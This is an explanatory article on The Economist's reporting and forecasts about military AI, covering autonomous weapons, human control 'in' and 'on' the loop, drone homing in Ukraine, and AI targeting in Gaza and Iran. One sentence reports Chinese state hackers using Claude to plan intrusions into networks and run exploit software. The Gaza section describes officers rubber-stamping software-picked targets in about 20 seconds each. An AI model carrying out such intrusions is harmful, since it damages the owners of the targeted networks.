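# The Economist on military AI and autonomous weapons

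## What The Economist has published on war and AI since 2012

The Economist is a weekly magazine of politics, business and world affairs, edited in London since 1843. It has argued about armed robots and artificial intelligence (AI) in war since 2012, and it set out its argument most fully in June 2024. It said then that AI would change war mainly through how officers find targets and direct their forces, and less through "killer robots". Several of its forecasts from this period are now old enough to check.

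### The paper, its writers and its readers

James Wilson, the founder, wrote nearly all of the first few issues himself, using "we" so that they sounded like the work of a staff. According to The Economist, anonymity now lets its many journalists speak with one voice.

How far an article represents the paper's own opinion depends on its format. A leader is an unsigned editorial. Staff debate the leaders in weekly meetings open to everyone in editorial, and the resulting opinions and recommendations are those of the whole paper. A briefing is a long reported article, also unsigned, and often runs with a leader on the same subject. Shorter reports fill the regional and business pages. A special report is a set of articles on one topic, nearly always by a single author, who is named only at the head of the opening article. Its forecasts are therefore that writer's own.

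Matthew Symonds wrote The Economist's special report on future war, published in January 2018. Later that year Shashank Joshi joined from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think-tank, and he was defence editor for nearly eight years. In April 2026, *Joshi named Washington bureau chief for The Economist* (Roush, 2026) reported his move to the Washington job. His successor as defence editor is Alex Turner, a British Army officer with more than 25 years' service, who is due to start in September 2026.

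How much of the unsigned coverage Joshi wrote is partly a guess based on his post, but some pieces are certainly his. A university research portal in Brussels credits him with the briefing *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* (2019), he signed a special report in 2023, and Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026) names him as the writer of a farewell essay that May.

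*The Economist* has 1.25m subscribers with a median age of 61, according to *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026). The evidence that officials read it is anecdotal, and none of it shows that a leader ever changed a policy because of it. *How the Economist Shaped the Liberal Mind* (RealClearBooks, 2019) recounts that world leaders visit its offices and that Britain's chancellor invites the editors to Downing Street each year to discuss the Budget. Turner said that as a soldier he had "drawn heavily" on its defence coverage, but he said so in the announcement of his own hiring as defence editor, reproduced in *The Economist hires Turner as defense editor* (Roush, 2026).

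The paper also has ties to the industry it writes about. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sponsors its "Insider" video shows, as the paper disclosed in *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic*, an article on the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, was on The Economist's board in 2021.

### The main pieces in order

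- June 2012: in the leader *Robot ethics* (2012), The Economist asked for laws to settle who is at fault when an autonomous drone strike goes wrong.
- January 2018: Symonds's special report looked about 20 years ahead and gave a chapter to military robots.
- April 2018: a review of Paul Scharre's book "Army of None", *When weapons can think for themselves*, raised the difficulty of verifying limits on weapons whose autonomy lies in their software.
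- January 2019: the leader *How to tame autonomous weapons*, published with Joshi's briefing, backed controls short of a ban.
- September 2019: the leader *Artificial intelligence and war* (2019) and a longer companion article, *Artificial intelligence is changing every aspect of war*, turned from robots to software that advises generals.
- July 2023: Joshi's special report drew lessons from Ukraine.
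- April 2024: an article examined Israel's use of AI to pick targets in Gaza.
- June 2024: the leader *AI will transform the character of warfare* and the briefing *An AI-assisted general staff may be more important than killer robots* (2024) put command and targeting at the centre.
- February 2025: the cover story, which Joshi announced on social media, was about reforming the Pentagon.
- February 2026: *Should AI labs unquestioningly obey the Pentagon's orders?* covered the start of the row between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, America's defence secretary.
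- March 2026: the paper returned to the row in a leader and in a long article, *An AI disaster is getting ever closer* (2026), and reported on targeting software in the American and Israeli war on Iran in *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*.
- April 2026: the issue of April 25th carried an article on how Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX, three technology firms, are changing American warfare.
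- May 2026: Joshi reviewed his eight years in the essay *Wars Are Hard to Win* (2026).

### Kill chains, loops and the character of war

A kill chain is the series of steps from searching for a target to striking it and checking the damage. To hit a tank hidden in a wood, for example, an army has to spot it in a satellite picture or drone video, make sure it isn't a decoy, find a weapon within range, get permission, fire, and then look again. An army that shortens any of these steps can hit the tank before it moves.

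Decision-support systems work on the middle of the chain. They combine phone records, satellite images and other intelligence to suggest targets, weapons or plans for a person to approve. The idea is older than today's AI. The Economist's 2024 briefing cited the American computers that processed readings from acoustic and smell sensors in Vietnam as a primitive example. The newer systems have far more data and computing power, and they blur an old division between intelligence staff, who make sense of information, and command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems by which officers direct forces.

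Human control over a weapon is usually described in terms of a loop. In *The future of war*, the opening chapter of the 2018 special report, Symonds distinguished three positions. A person in the loop stays in charge of the critical decisions, as when a remote operator pulls the trigger for a drone strike. A person on the loop supervises the machine and can intervene at any stage. When people are out of the loop, the machine carries out its mission after launch without any intervention.

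The same weapon can move between these positions. The Harop, an Israeli drone, can loiter for up to six hours and dive on an air-defence radar when the radar lights up, or it can obey a remote pilot. Joshi pointed out in *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* that whether it is autonomous depends on the program loaded when it flies, not on the hardware. The Phalanx gun on American warships has a mode in which it fires at anything it detects heading for the ship. A British officer told Joshi that human control of such a gun consists of switching that mode on and then off. Both weapons fit the usual meaning of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, although governments disagree on the exact definition. Joshi cited a Stockholm research institute's count of 49 deployed systems in 2017 that could select and attack targets in this way.

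Strategists also distinguish the character of war, or how people fight, which changes all the time, from its nature as organised violence for political ends, which many of them hold stays the same. The Economist has not always kept the two apart. Symonds opened his special report by calling war "still a contest of wills" whose character was changing, but the line under the headline of his robotics chapter said robots and swarms were changing the "nature" of warfare. That wording may have been deliberate, because in the chapter Frank Hoffman, of America's National Defence University, suggested that the new machines might alter even war's nature by making will, fear and the spark of genius count for less. The headline of the June 2024 leader used "character".

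### What the 2018 special report forecast

Symonds wrote with earlier forecasters' failures in mind. European general staffs concluded from Prussia's quick victory over France in 1870 that railways and fast-firing artillery would make wars short, and the western front proved them wrong. In the 1930s, many believed that bombing cities would bring almost immediate surrender. Symonds promised humility and limited his forecast to about 20 years. Hughes (2018), in *Predicting future trends in warfare*, judged the result well researched, with some caveats.

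The robotics chapter, *Getting to grips with military robotics*, starts by distinguishing automatic machines, which follow a preset routine, from autonomous ones, which build a picture of the world from their sensors and choose among courses of action as they go. An autonomous machine's performance therefore depends on how accurate that picture is and how quickly it updates. Symonds also distinguished narrow AI, which does one task very well, from general AI, which could do almost anything a human mind can. He thought that narrow AI alone was close to bringing about a military revolution, and that the quality of each side's algorithms might become the most decisive factor on the battlefield.

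Symonds's main source was Robert Work, who as America's deputy defence secretary had championed a plan to regain a military edge through robotics and data. Work was more interested in machines that help people decide faster, and in teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, than in drones themselves. Before leaving office he set up an "algorithmic-warfare team" to see whether AI could help hunt Islamic State fighters in Syria and mobile missile launchers in North Korea. Symonds gave the team one sentence, but its project, Maven, has mattered more than most of the robots in the chapter. Maven began in 2017 with the analysis of drone footage and grew into the targeting system that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

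He wrote that combat might speed up until people could no longer keep up. Targeting is close to that point. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or roughly 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. One American general wants his command to develop at least 1,500 targets a day, which a colleague conceded is beyond human scope. Movement on the ground, however, has slowed. In February 2026 Ukrainian soldiers trying to join comrades in the town of Myrnohrad had to creep through forests, sometimes for weeks, because drones made the roads impassable to vehicles. Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, thinks large-scale manoeuvre will return only when robots fight robots at machine speed.

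Swarms were seen as potentially the biggest change of all. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, argued that America had come to rely on too few machines, each too costly to lose: well over $100m for an F-35 fighter, $2.7bn for an attack submarine, nearly $20bn for an aircraft carrier with its planes. Large numbers of cheap drones, sharing information and working out for themselves how to carry out a mission, would spread that risk. Armies now have the numbers Scharre wanted, but much less of the co-ordination. Russia and Ukraine each produce thousands of cheap "first-person view" drones a day, which a pilot steers by camera. But Joshi's farewell essay describes them hunting "one-on-one", many of them now on the end of a fibre-optic cable, and in June 2024 the paper still described self-directing swarms as something that would come "eventually".

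Robot wingmen have achieved less. Symonds expected drones to fly ahead of and alongside piloted jets. The pilot would set the goal, and the drone would choose how to reach it from a predefined set of actions. In 2024 a senior Pentagon official told The Economist that there had been serious progress on such aircraft. But piloted jets with long-range missiles made the most serious strikes in the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, and piloted American and Israeli jets led the bombing of Iran.

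Work predicted that ten years on, "if the first through a breach isn't a fricking robot, shame on us." Counting from the report's publication, that means January 2028. Ground robots are now routine in Ukraine, whose forces sent them on more than 24,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, many of them to evacuate the wounded. But the plan that Joshi reported from the analyst Rob Lee still relies on armoured vehicles for a breach, which would be a gap in the Russian drone screen that troops could pour through. Work may yet be right, since one adviser to Ukraine's high command would already rather send a few dozen tracked robots than a tank.

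Symonds's estimate that general AI might be at least 20 years off is the one that looks weakest now. His evidence of progress was AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go. As of late 2026, general-purpose models reason, plan, write software and carry out long tasks with little help. In March The Economist described a case in which state-sponsored Chinese hackers asked Claude to work out how to break into a set of networks, and within an hour it was running new software to exploit their weaknesses. Whether such models already amount to general AI is debatable, but a wait until 2038 or later no longer looks plausible.

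### Mass still counts: the 2023 special report

Five years after Symonds, Joshi drew an older lesson from the war in Ukraine, summed up in his article's subheading as "Mass still counts". *The war in Ukraine shows how technology is changing the battlefield*, titled "Ypres with AI" in print, went back to the Soviet generals of the 1970s, who saw America linking long-range precision weapons to sensors and called the combination a "reconnaissance-strike complex". America's easy victory over Iraq in 1991 seemed to prove that an army that could paralyse its enemy with accurate strikes on headquarters and supplies would not need to fight over trenches. In Ukraine, armies had sensors and precision weapons but still fought over trenches.

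Joshi used "mass" to mean the quantity of soldiers, guns and ammunition. In *The Future of War, Part 1*, the defence analyst Shurkin picked out two related lessons, that supply matters as much as ever and that armies must scatter to survive long-range fire yet still gather to attack. Shurkin compared Joshi's report to an old dispute among naval theorists. One school thought that inventions such as the torpedo boat changed the principles of war. The other, which won, thought that they changed only tactics. Symonds's robotics chapter leans towards the first school and Joshi's report towards the second.

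Symonds and Shurkin both saw robots as a source of mass. Symonds listed it first among the advantages of swarms, and Shurkin thought robots were the only way for Western armies to regain it, since their voters would not accept a return to conscription. But achieving it can take many robots. Joshi later reported that a Ukrainian brigade had needed more than 60 drones in 2025 to stop two Russian "turtle tanks", armoured vehicles with heavy added protection, and that one of them would have got through if its gearbox had not failed.

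## The 2024 argument: faster command, larger wars and who gains

A year after Joshi's report on Ukraine, The Economist gave another reason to think armies would need more of everything. In the leader *AI will transform the character of warfare*, it argued that software would soon pick out more targets than armies had weapons to hit. This claim is part of a longer argument that runs from the causes of the boom in military AI to the countries likely to gain from it.

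### The argument step by step

The Economist gave three causes. Both armies in the Ukraine war had fitted their drones with small, cheap chips that provided the kind of guidance once reserved for a superpower's missiles. AI was improving fast at recognising objects and at solving harder problems. And America and China each thought that AI was the key to beating the other.

The Economist put more weight on software used earlier in the kill chain than on the more noticeable drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to their pilot. Software can find every tank in a thousand satellite images, use heat, sound and radio waves to distinguish real tanks from decoys, and match each target to a suitable weapon. In time, decision-support systems might interpret data from an entire battlefield.

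Once finding and hitting a target takes only minutes or seconds, a person who has to approve each strike slows the process down. The Economist therefore expected people to move from approving strikes ("in the loop") to supervising the software ("on the loop"). Paradoxically, it argued, armies would see the battlefield more clearly, but officers would find it harder to understand why their software recommended a strike, and checking would take time that an enemy could use. An army that tightly restricted its software would fear losing to one that didn't. With fewer pauses in the fighting, governments would also find it harder to agree truces or stop an escalation.

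The rest of the argument is about size. An army that can identify tens of thousands of targets needs tens of thousands of weapons, and if defenders have the advantage, attackers need even more. Drones may get cheaper, but the networks that connect them will not. These networks need vast amounts of training data and cloud servers that can handle secret information, and the army, navy and air force have to merge records they now keep separately. Big countries can afford this. Of the two biggest, The Economist thought America was ahead in the most advanced models, and it doubted that authoritarian armies would make full use of a technology that gives junior officers more knowledge. It proposed a few restraints and ended by predicting that the armies that master the technology first "will probably prevail" and that everyone else is "likely to be a victim".

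### The evidence for faster command

The briefing that ran with the leader opened with a British experiment. In late 2021 the Royal Navy asked Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for a better way to co-ordinate a hypothetical commando team in the Caribbean with a frigate's missiles. Within 12 weeks the two firms, working with BAE Systems, Anduril and other contractors, demonstrated StormCloud in Somerset. Its radios linked marines, drones and other sensors so that each could see what the others saw. Small computers, strapped to the commandos' vehicles with bungee cords, processed some of the data, and satellites carried the rest to distant servers. The software decided where each drone should fly, identified objects on the ground and suggested a weapon for each target.

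An officer who worked on StormCloud told The Economist that it was "miles ahead" of human officers in a conventional headquarters for speed and reliability. He was judging his own project, and the briefing gave no times or error rates. The project's second round received £10m. An officer on the project said that if Britain had been really worried about a war, it would have spent more than £100m and fielded the system within weeks or months.

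America's Maven was further along. In May 2024 the head of the agency that runs it said it was already producing many detections, but it still fell short of its aim of matching human analysts and struggled with partly hidden weapons. Other projects were closer to research. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative technology, was working on software to generate new war plans during a battle. The RAND Corporation, a think-tank, found that AI could suggest "high-quality" responses to a threat against a satellite.

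The briefing's most precise figure for savings came from RAND, which had found that predicting when parts of the A-10C attack aircraft would need maintenance could save America's air force $25m a month. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) describe the test in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. A flying unit deploys with enough spare parts to last 30 days, and the air force chooses them with software that assumes a probability distribution for failures. The researchers compared this method with machine-learning models trained on past records. The AI predicted failures better and at lower cost. But the old method came close once they updated it with data, so much of the gain may come from better records rather than from AI. Those records were hard to get because staff had to extract them by hand through drop-down lists and nested menus.

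The air force has not followed this up quickly. In the summer of 2026 Brigadier General William Ottati, who buys its transport aircraft, described the service to reporters as having "our foot in the pool" and said it needed to jump in deeper, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

The briefing also quoted people who thought the subject overblown. Sir Chris Deverell, a retired British general, said that people talk as if AI were everywhere in defence "when it is almost nowhere", and complained of "innovation theatre". The Pentagon was spending less than 1% of its budget on software, a figure often repeated by defence start-ups, which want to sell it more. Deverell's remark is no longer true of American targeting. In 2026 a European general told The Economist that armed forces were moving from ten targets a day to 300, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* described AI tools spreading through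 both office systems and those used on operations.

But joining the systems together remains difficult. Joshi reported in his farewell essay that British targeting staff use more than 270 applications on 20 computer systems, some so incompatible that a person has to roll a chair from one terminal to the next. Even so, Britain's army chief says the time from spotting a target to firing at it has fallen by 33%. That is useful, but much less than the cut from hours to minutes estimated in a source the briefing cited.

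People have stayed in the loop, at least formally. The briefing quotes a British officer as saying that there was "just about always time for somebody to say yes or no". During the Iran war Admiral Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, promised that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, Chatham House (2026) reported. At 400 targets a day, one person approving all of them, working around the clock, would have 3.6 minutes for each. At 5,000 a day, which the journalist Katrina Manson reports as the expected output of Maven combined with large language models, it would be 17 seconds. Commands share the work among many people, but the leader's forecast could come true even if a person still approves every target.

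### America and China

To compare America and China, the briefing cited Epoch AI, a data firm, which counted 61 notable machine-learning models from America in 2023, 25 from Europe and 15 from China. It also cited procurement research which found that the American and Chinese armed forces were giving similar amounts of attention to similar uses of AI.

That research was already old. CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, had studied 300 American and 119 Chinese purchase contracts from April to November 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting business. It found no sign that either side was spending much on AI for command and control, where the briefing expected AI to matter most, but warned that its methods might have missed such spending.

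Newer evidence makes China look less sluggish. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. The army sought decision-support systems, software to merge data from many sensors, and other tools for use on land, at sea, in the air and beyond. Bresnick had told the briefing that China faced "significant headwinds" in military AI. He and his co-authors now describe "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation", at a speed that the Pentagon's buying system cannot match, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. The Chinese army may never get what it requested, however.

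Ideology could also have the opposite effect. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Georgetown researchers worry that the Chinese army will use AI to make up for weak and inexperienced officers. A high command that distrusts its junior officers has a reason to adopt such software quickly, and may rely on it too much.

The military value of America's lead in frontier models is also open to doubt. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the AI with the largest military consequences is built for single tasks, such as recognising targets or assessing damage, and that large language models matter less. Manson's figure for Maven is evidence against this, since it depends on adding models such as Anthropic's Claude.

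### Attack, defence and truces

The Economist hedged its forecast about attack and defence. AI might favour defenders, who can hunker down while attackers have to break cover. Or it might tempt attackers to strike first with massive force, to destroy the sensors and networks on which an AI-enabled army depends. The forecast is almost impossible to refute, because both a long stalemate and a surprise attack would fit it.

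"Favour" can mean several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that writers use the balance between attack and defence to cover how likely states are to attack, how much damage they can do, and how difficult or efficient each kind of operation is. Defending a trench can get easier while a surprise attack stays tempting, so the claim that AI favours defenders and the claim that it favours striking first need separate tests. The first would be wrong if armies with similar equipment regularly broke through heavily watched fronts with bearable losses. The second would be wrong if governments facing AI-enabled enemies did not attack those enemies' networks, or if planners came to see such attacks as a waste of effort.

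The war in Ukraine supports the claim about defenders. The belt of ground in which drones and artillery make movement lethal was once 5km deep and is now often closer to 30km. Two of the experts in Joshi's essay doubt that this is a general rule. Stephen Biddle of Columbia University thinks the sensor revolution is "easy to exaggerate". Weapons have become less effective before, as when jamming cut the hit rate of America's satellite-guided Excalibur shells from 70% to 6% within months. William Owen, who edits Military Strategy Magazine, thinks better armies would not have got stuck. He says the $3,000 drones of Russia or Ukraine would be "mostly, if not completely, irrelevant" against first-rate Israeli equipment and training.

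Lebanon offers a partial test of Owen's view. Israel controlled the air there and had far better surveillance than Hizbullah, yet its soldiers had to clear villages on foot and take casualties, as the Austrian analyst Franz-Stefan Gady told The Economist. But the Israelis answered Hizbullah's new drones by pushing deeper into the country, so there was no deadlock. The test is only partial because Hizbullah is a much smaller opponent than Russia, and no army of the kind Owen has in mind has yet attacked a front like Ukraine's.

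Iran is a better test of whether striking first works. America and Israel began the war with a surprise attack that hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, the first strikes came faster than Iran could respond, but America had no operation ready to exploit the confusion, and the advantage of moving first soon faded. Killing Khamenei used up the greatest source of leverage before any bargaining had begun. By August 2026, five months of unchallenged control of the air had not made Iran comply.

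Iran attacked early-warning radars and headquarters, and it made computing and data centres a primary military target, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*. The Economist's leader was right about what armies would want to hit. But Iran was retaliating, and it had no major AI network of its own for America to destroy. The case that worried The Economist, in which each side can blind the other by shooting first, hasn't happened yet.

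The forecast about truces has done badly if taken literally. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts between February and August, both of which stopped the fighting for a while. The campaign became a series of strikes separated by pauses, rather than the unbroken combat The Economist feared. Neither effort produced a lasting settlement, and MacCammon's *The Iran peace deal expires* (2026) reported that the peace agreement had lapsed by August 20th. But the United States and Iran still disagreed over the Strait of Hormuz, and there is little sign that the speed of anyone's software prevented a settlement.

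### Big countries or cheap weapons?

In May 2026 The Economist seemed to change its mind about who gains. The leader *Smart tech is making war a dumber choice* (2026), which ran with Joshi's farewell essay, argued that weaker states now find it easier to hold off stronger ones and wear them down, because they too can afford precision-guided weapons. America had hit 13,000 targets in Iran, about 400 a day by Joshi's figure, and Israel had hit thousands more. Yet American intelligence agencies thought three-quarters of Iran's missile launchers and 70% of its missiles had survived.

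Those figures understate the bombing's effect, because a launcher that stays hidden survives but doesn't fire. Two weeks into the war, in *No save point*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk, Joshi clearly credited the Americans with suppressing missiles. He said Iran was having enormous trouble bringing its launchers out and its rate of fire had dropped substantially. In 1991, by contrast, America and its allies flew more than 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that they destroyed a single launcher. Fast targeting was much less useful against Iran's Shahed drones, which kept coming.

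The two leaders' claims about cost are compatible because they are about different purchases. The 2024 leader covered the network that lets an army see and direct a whole battlefield, while the 2026 leader covered the drones and missiles that let a defender avoid losing. Iran could keep tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz by credibly threatening to shoot at them. America wanted the strait open, so it had to find Iran's weapons, which takes satellites, aircraft and a great deal of software.

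They do conflict over who wins. America had mastered this technology earlier and better than almost anyone, but it did not prevail. Joshi's explanation is that targeting had replaced strategy. He asked whether 4,000 targets a day would have been "commensurately more effective" than 400, and recalled that American units in Vietnam earned leave and medals for reporting more bodies. The 2024 leader's one good defence is that it was mainly about wars between great powers. Such a war might depend on how fast each side can destroy the other's ships and aircraft, and Iran provides little evidence about that.

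Ukraine complicates the distinction between big and small countries. It has held off a much larger army with cheap drones, but American allies have also used Maven on its behalf since 2022. A small country with rich allies can therefore benefit from the expensive network. Big countries can also copy the cheap weapons. America used its own version of the Shahed against Iran, as the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* described.

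If both sides buy cheap weapons, the advantage may go to whichever can produce more, as The Economist expected in its 2024 leader. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026), supports this part of the argument. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the report's example of 300 superb autonomous fighters against 950 simpler drones. Each fighter is nine times as deadly as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the first world war, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500. Under this law, the drones win and about 300 of them survive.

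The drone force may also be cheaper. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a fairly simple robotic fighter, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. But Lanchester's law assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at every enemy, which jamming and decoys are designed to prevent.

America has already experienced the shortage that the 2024 leader predicted. The war on Iran quickly began to exhaust America's stocks of expensive munitions, and by August the country was also worried about interceptors.

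### What the sceptics doubt

Some writers think AI will change war more deeply than The Economist expects. In the briefing, Kenneth Payne of King's College London says that machine and human intelligence together might bring "the most revolutionary change since the discovery of writing". Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, is more cautious. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Freedman, 2023), he accepts that machines will make a substantial difference on narrow problems with plenty of data, but argues that war is a violent duel and that the data may be incomplete or corrupted. He agrees with the 2024 leader that size matters, because only a few countries have the chips and computing power to be big players in developing AI.

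An enemy can also use AI to spoil the data. RAND's researchers expect "fog of war machines", a term from a 2019 article in War on the Rocks, a defence website. Such software would manage swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. The side doing the searching could not fix this simply by buying more computers, because the problem of combining data from many sensors becomes unmanageable as it grows. RAND's account suggests that armies' view of the battlefield may get worse, whereas the 2024 leader expected AI to make it clearer, even if officers understood less of their own software.

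The most thorough objection comes from Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, who thinks war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". Lindsay's paper, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, starts from the economics of AI. It argues that as AI makes prediction easier, good data become more valuable, as does sound judgment about what to predict and how to use the answer. Companies get both from a peaceful, well-regulated economy in which the same situation comes up millions of times. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and the enemy tries to make them even less alike.

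He draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it had to work. He said that military software becomes reliable because programmers keep fixing it in the field, and that a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would give them no chance to do so. The A-10C study had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because its records came from peacetime and its models could not predict very rare failures, which may be more common in war.

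Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, has one answer. He expects AI to matter most against distinctive targets, such as a fleet of landing craft in the Taiwan Strait, and he says that 99% of a war with China will already have happened in simulations. But Luckey sells these weapons, and a simulation contains only what its makers thought of. Ukraine provides a stronger answer. A British air vice-marshal told Joshi that drone software there needs new code every few days and a larger upgrade about every six weeks. Parnas thought such constant repair essential, and a long war leaves time for it, but the opening days of a war over Taiwan would not.

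Joshi himself gave the best argument for faster targeting. Just before Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine moved many of its air defences, so Russia's first strikes hit their old positions. If Russia had updated its targets more quickly, it might have destroyed them and gained control of the air, which it has never had. Joshi thinks this "could have changed the course of the war".

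## AI in use: drones in Ukraine and target lists in Gaza and Iran

Russia's outdated targets in 2022 were a problem for headquarters. At the front in Ukraine, AI has mostly been used on a smaller scale, in chips that steer drones through the last stretch of their flight. In Gaza and Iran, armies have used software to help decide what to bomb.

### Ukraine: an answer to jamming

The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by radio, so a jammer near the target can cut the link when aim matters most. By early 2024 such jamming was "pervasive", said Gundbert Scherf of Helsing, a German military-AI firm, in an Economist article that Low (2024) reposted as *Ukraine's Cheap AI-Guided Drones Are Now More Lethal Over Longer Distances*. Changing frequencies was only a partial solution, because common frequencies, for which parts are easy to buy, are jammed the most, and rare ones need obscure hardware.

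Homing software lets a drone reach its target even if it loses the link to its pilot. The pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works, the software locks on to its image, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. In a test outside Kyiv, a drone locked on to a white Lada from 100 metres up, dived, and pulled away two metres short. The chips for this can cost as little as $100, according to The Economist's June 2024 briefing. The firm that ran the Lada test charges bulk buyers in Ukraine $50 to $100 for its module. Lorenz Meier of Auterion, a rival supplier, says he can train an operator in 30 minutes, because the result no longer depends on piloting skill.

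In June 2024 The Economist called the technology immature. Clutter and half-hidden objects confused it, as they confuse self-driving cars, and so did smoke and decoys. It might also fail to recognise a soldier trying to surrender. A former British officer conceded this but said that nobody can surrender to intense shellfire either. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit tried such systems told Euromaidan Press that they were "still raw, unfinished tech" and poor at following a vehicle over rough ground.

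The Economist's *Engines of war* (2025) cited a study by CSIS, a Washington think-tank, which found that automatic guidance could take control of a drone 2km or more from its target and raise the hit rate from 10-20% to 70-80%. An army would then need one or two drones for each hit, rather than five to ten. But the same article cited research by RUSI, the London think-tank where Joshi once worked, which found that most drones that reached armoured vehicles failed to destroy them. One Ukrainian officer said it had taken hours to stop a single tank with a drone, whereas five guided shells knocked out three tanks in two minutes once a drone had spotted them.

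It is harder to tell how common homing drones have become. Meier put them at fewer than a tenth of the total in late 2024, when Ukraine was on course to build about 2m drones a year, so there were probably fewer than 200,000. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that in mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War still thought neither side was fielding AI drones at scale. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, says large-scale use of the technology began that year on short-range drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The sources may disagree partly over what counts as "scale" in a country that, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, was making 4.5m first-person-view drones a year by 2025.

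The best recent figure is for fibre-optic drones, a rival to homing software as a way around jamming. They trail a cable and so have no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. At most 30% of that force's drones therefore rely on a radio link that homing software could replace. Jamming has pushed Ukraine towards autonomy, but also towards drones whose cable keeps a human pilot watching until impact.

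Autonomy is most advanced in drones that fly too far for a control cable. Ukraine's long-range drones navigate by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images, then switch to automatic control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). By May 2026 one Ukrainian corps was launching so many Hornet drones to hunt for supply trucks up to 100 miles from the front that the drones occasionally crossed paths, Trench Art reported in *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026).

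Most systems still automate only part of the job. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that they typically do not find, select and attack targets independently. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer called what exists "task-level autonomy". The Hornets come close to automating all of it. SkyFall, a drone-maker, has been quietly testing software that can single out people, according to a news report reposted by Low (2026). Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

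The Economist was right in 2024 that drones like these were not yet the main way AI was changing war, but it may have underestimated how soon they would matter. A former defence minister quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) says drones now carry out about 95% of Ukraine's battlefield strikes. At that scale, even if only a modest share are homing drones, machines complete a great many attacks.

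### Gaza: 37,000 names and 20 seconds

In 2016 two researchers, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, warned that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. The Economist's *Israel's use of AI in Gaza is coming under closer scrutiny* (2024) cited their warning and said that this "nightmarish vision" of nominal human control "seems to have come to pass in Gaza". The article attributed this serious charge to two reports by +972 Magazine, a left-wing Israeli outlet, and The Economist had not confirmed it.

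The more recent report, +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. According to Fortune's (2024) account of the report, the list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point. A second system, the Gospel, marked buildings as targets. A third, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man had entered his home, where the air force could bomb him along with his family.

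One source said in the extract published by Longreads (2024) that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The reported error rate of 10% came from the army's own check. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, an intelligence unit judged 90% of a random sample of Lavender's results correct, and the army then approved the system's extensive use. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This figure depends on the army's definition of a militant, which +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* called lax.

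The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to the Guardian. The IDF said that the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it contained no list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. It said that analysts had to check each target independently and commanders had to weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike. It also said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one.

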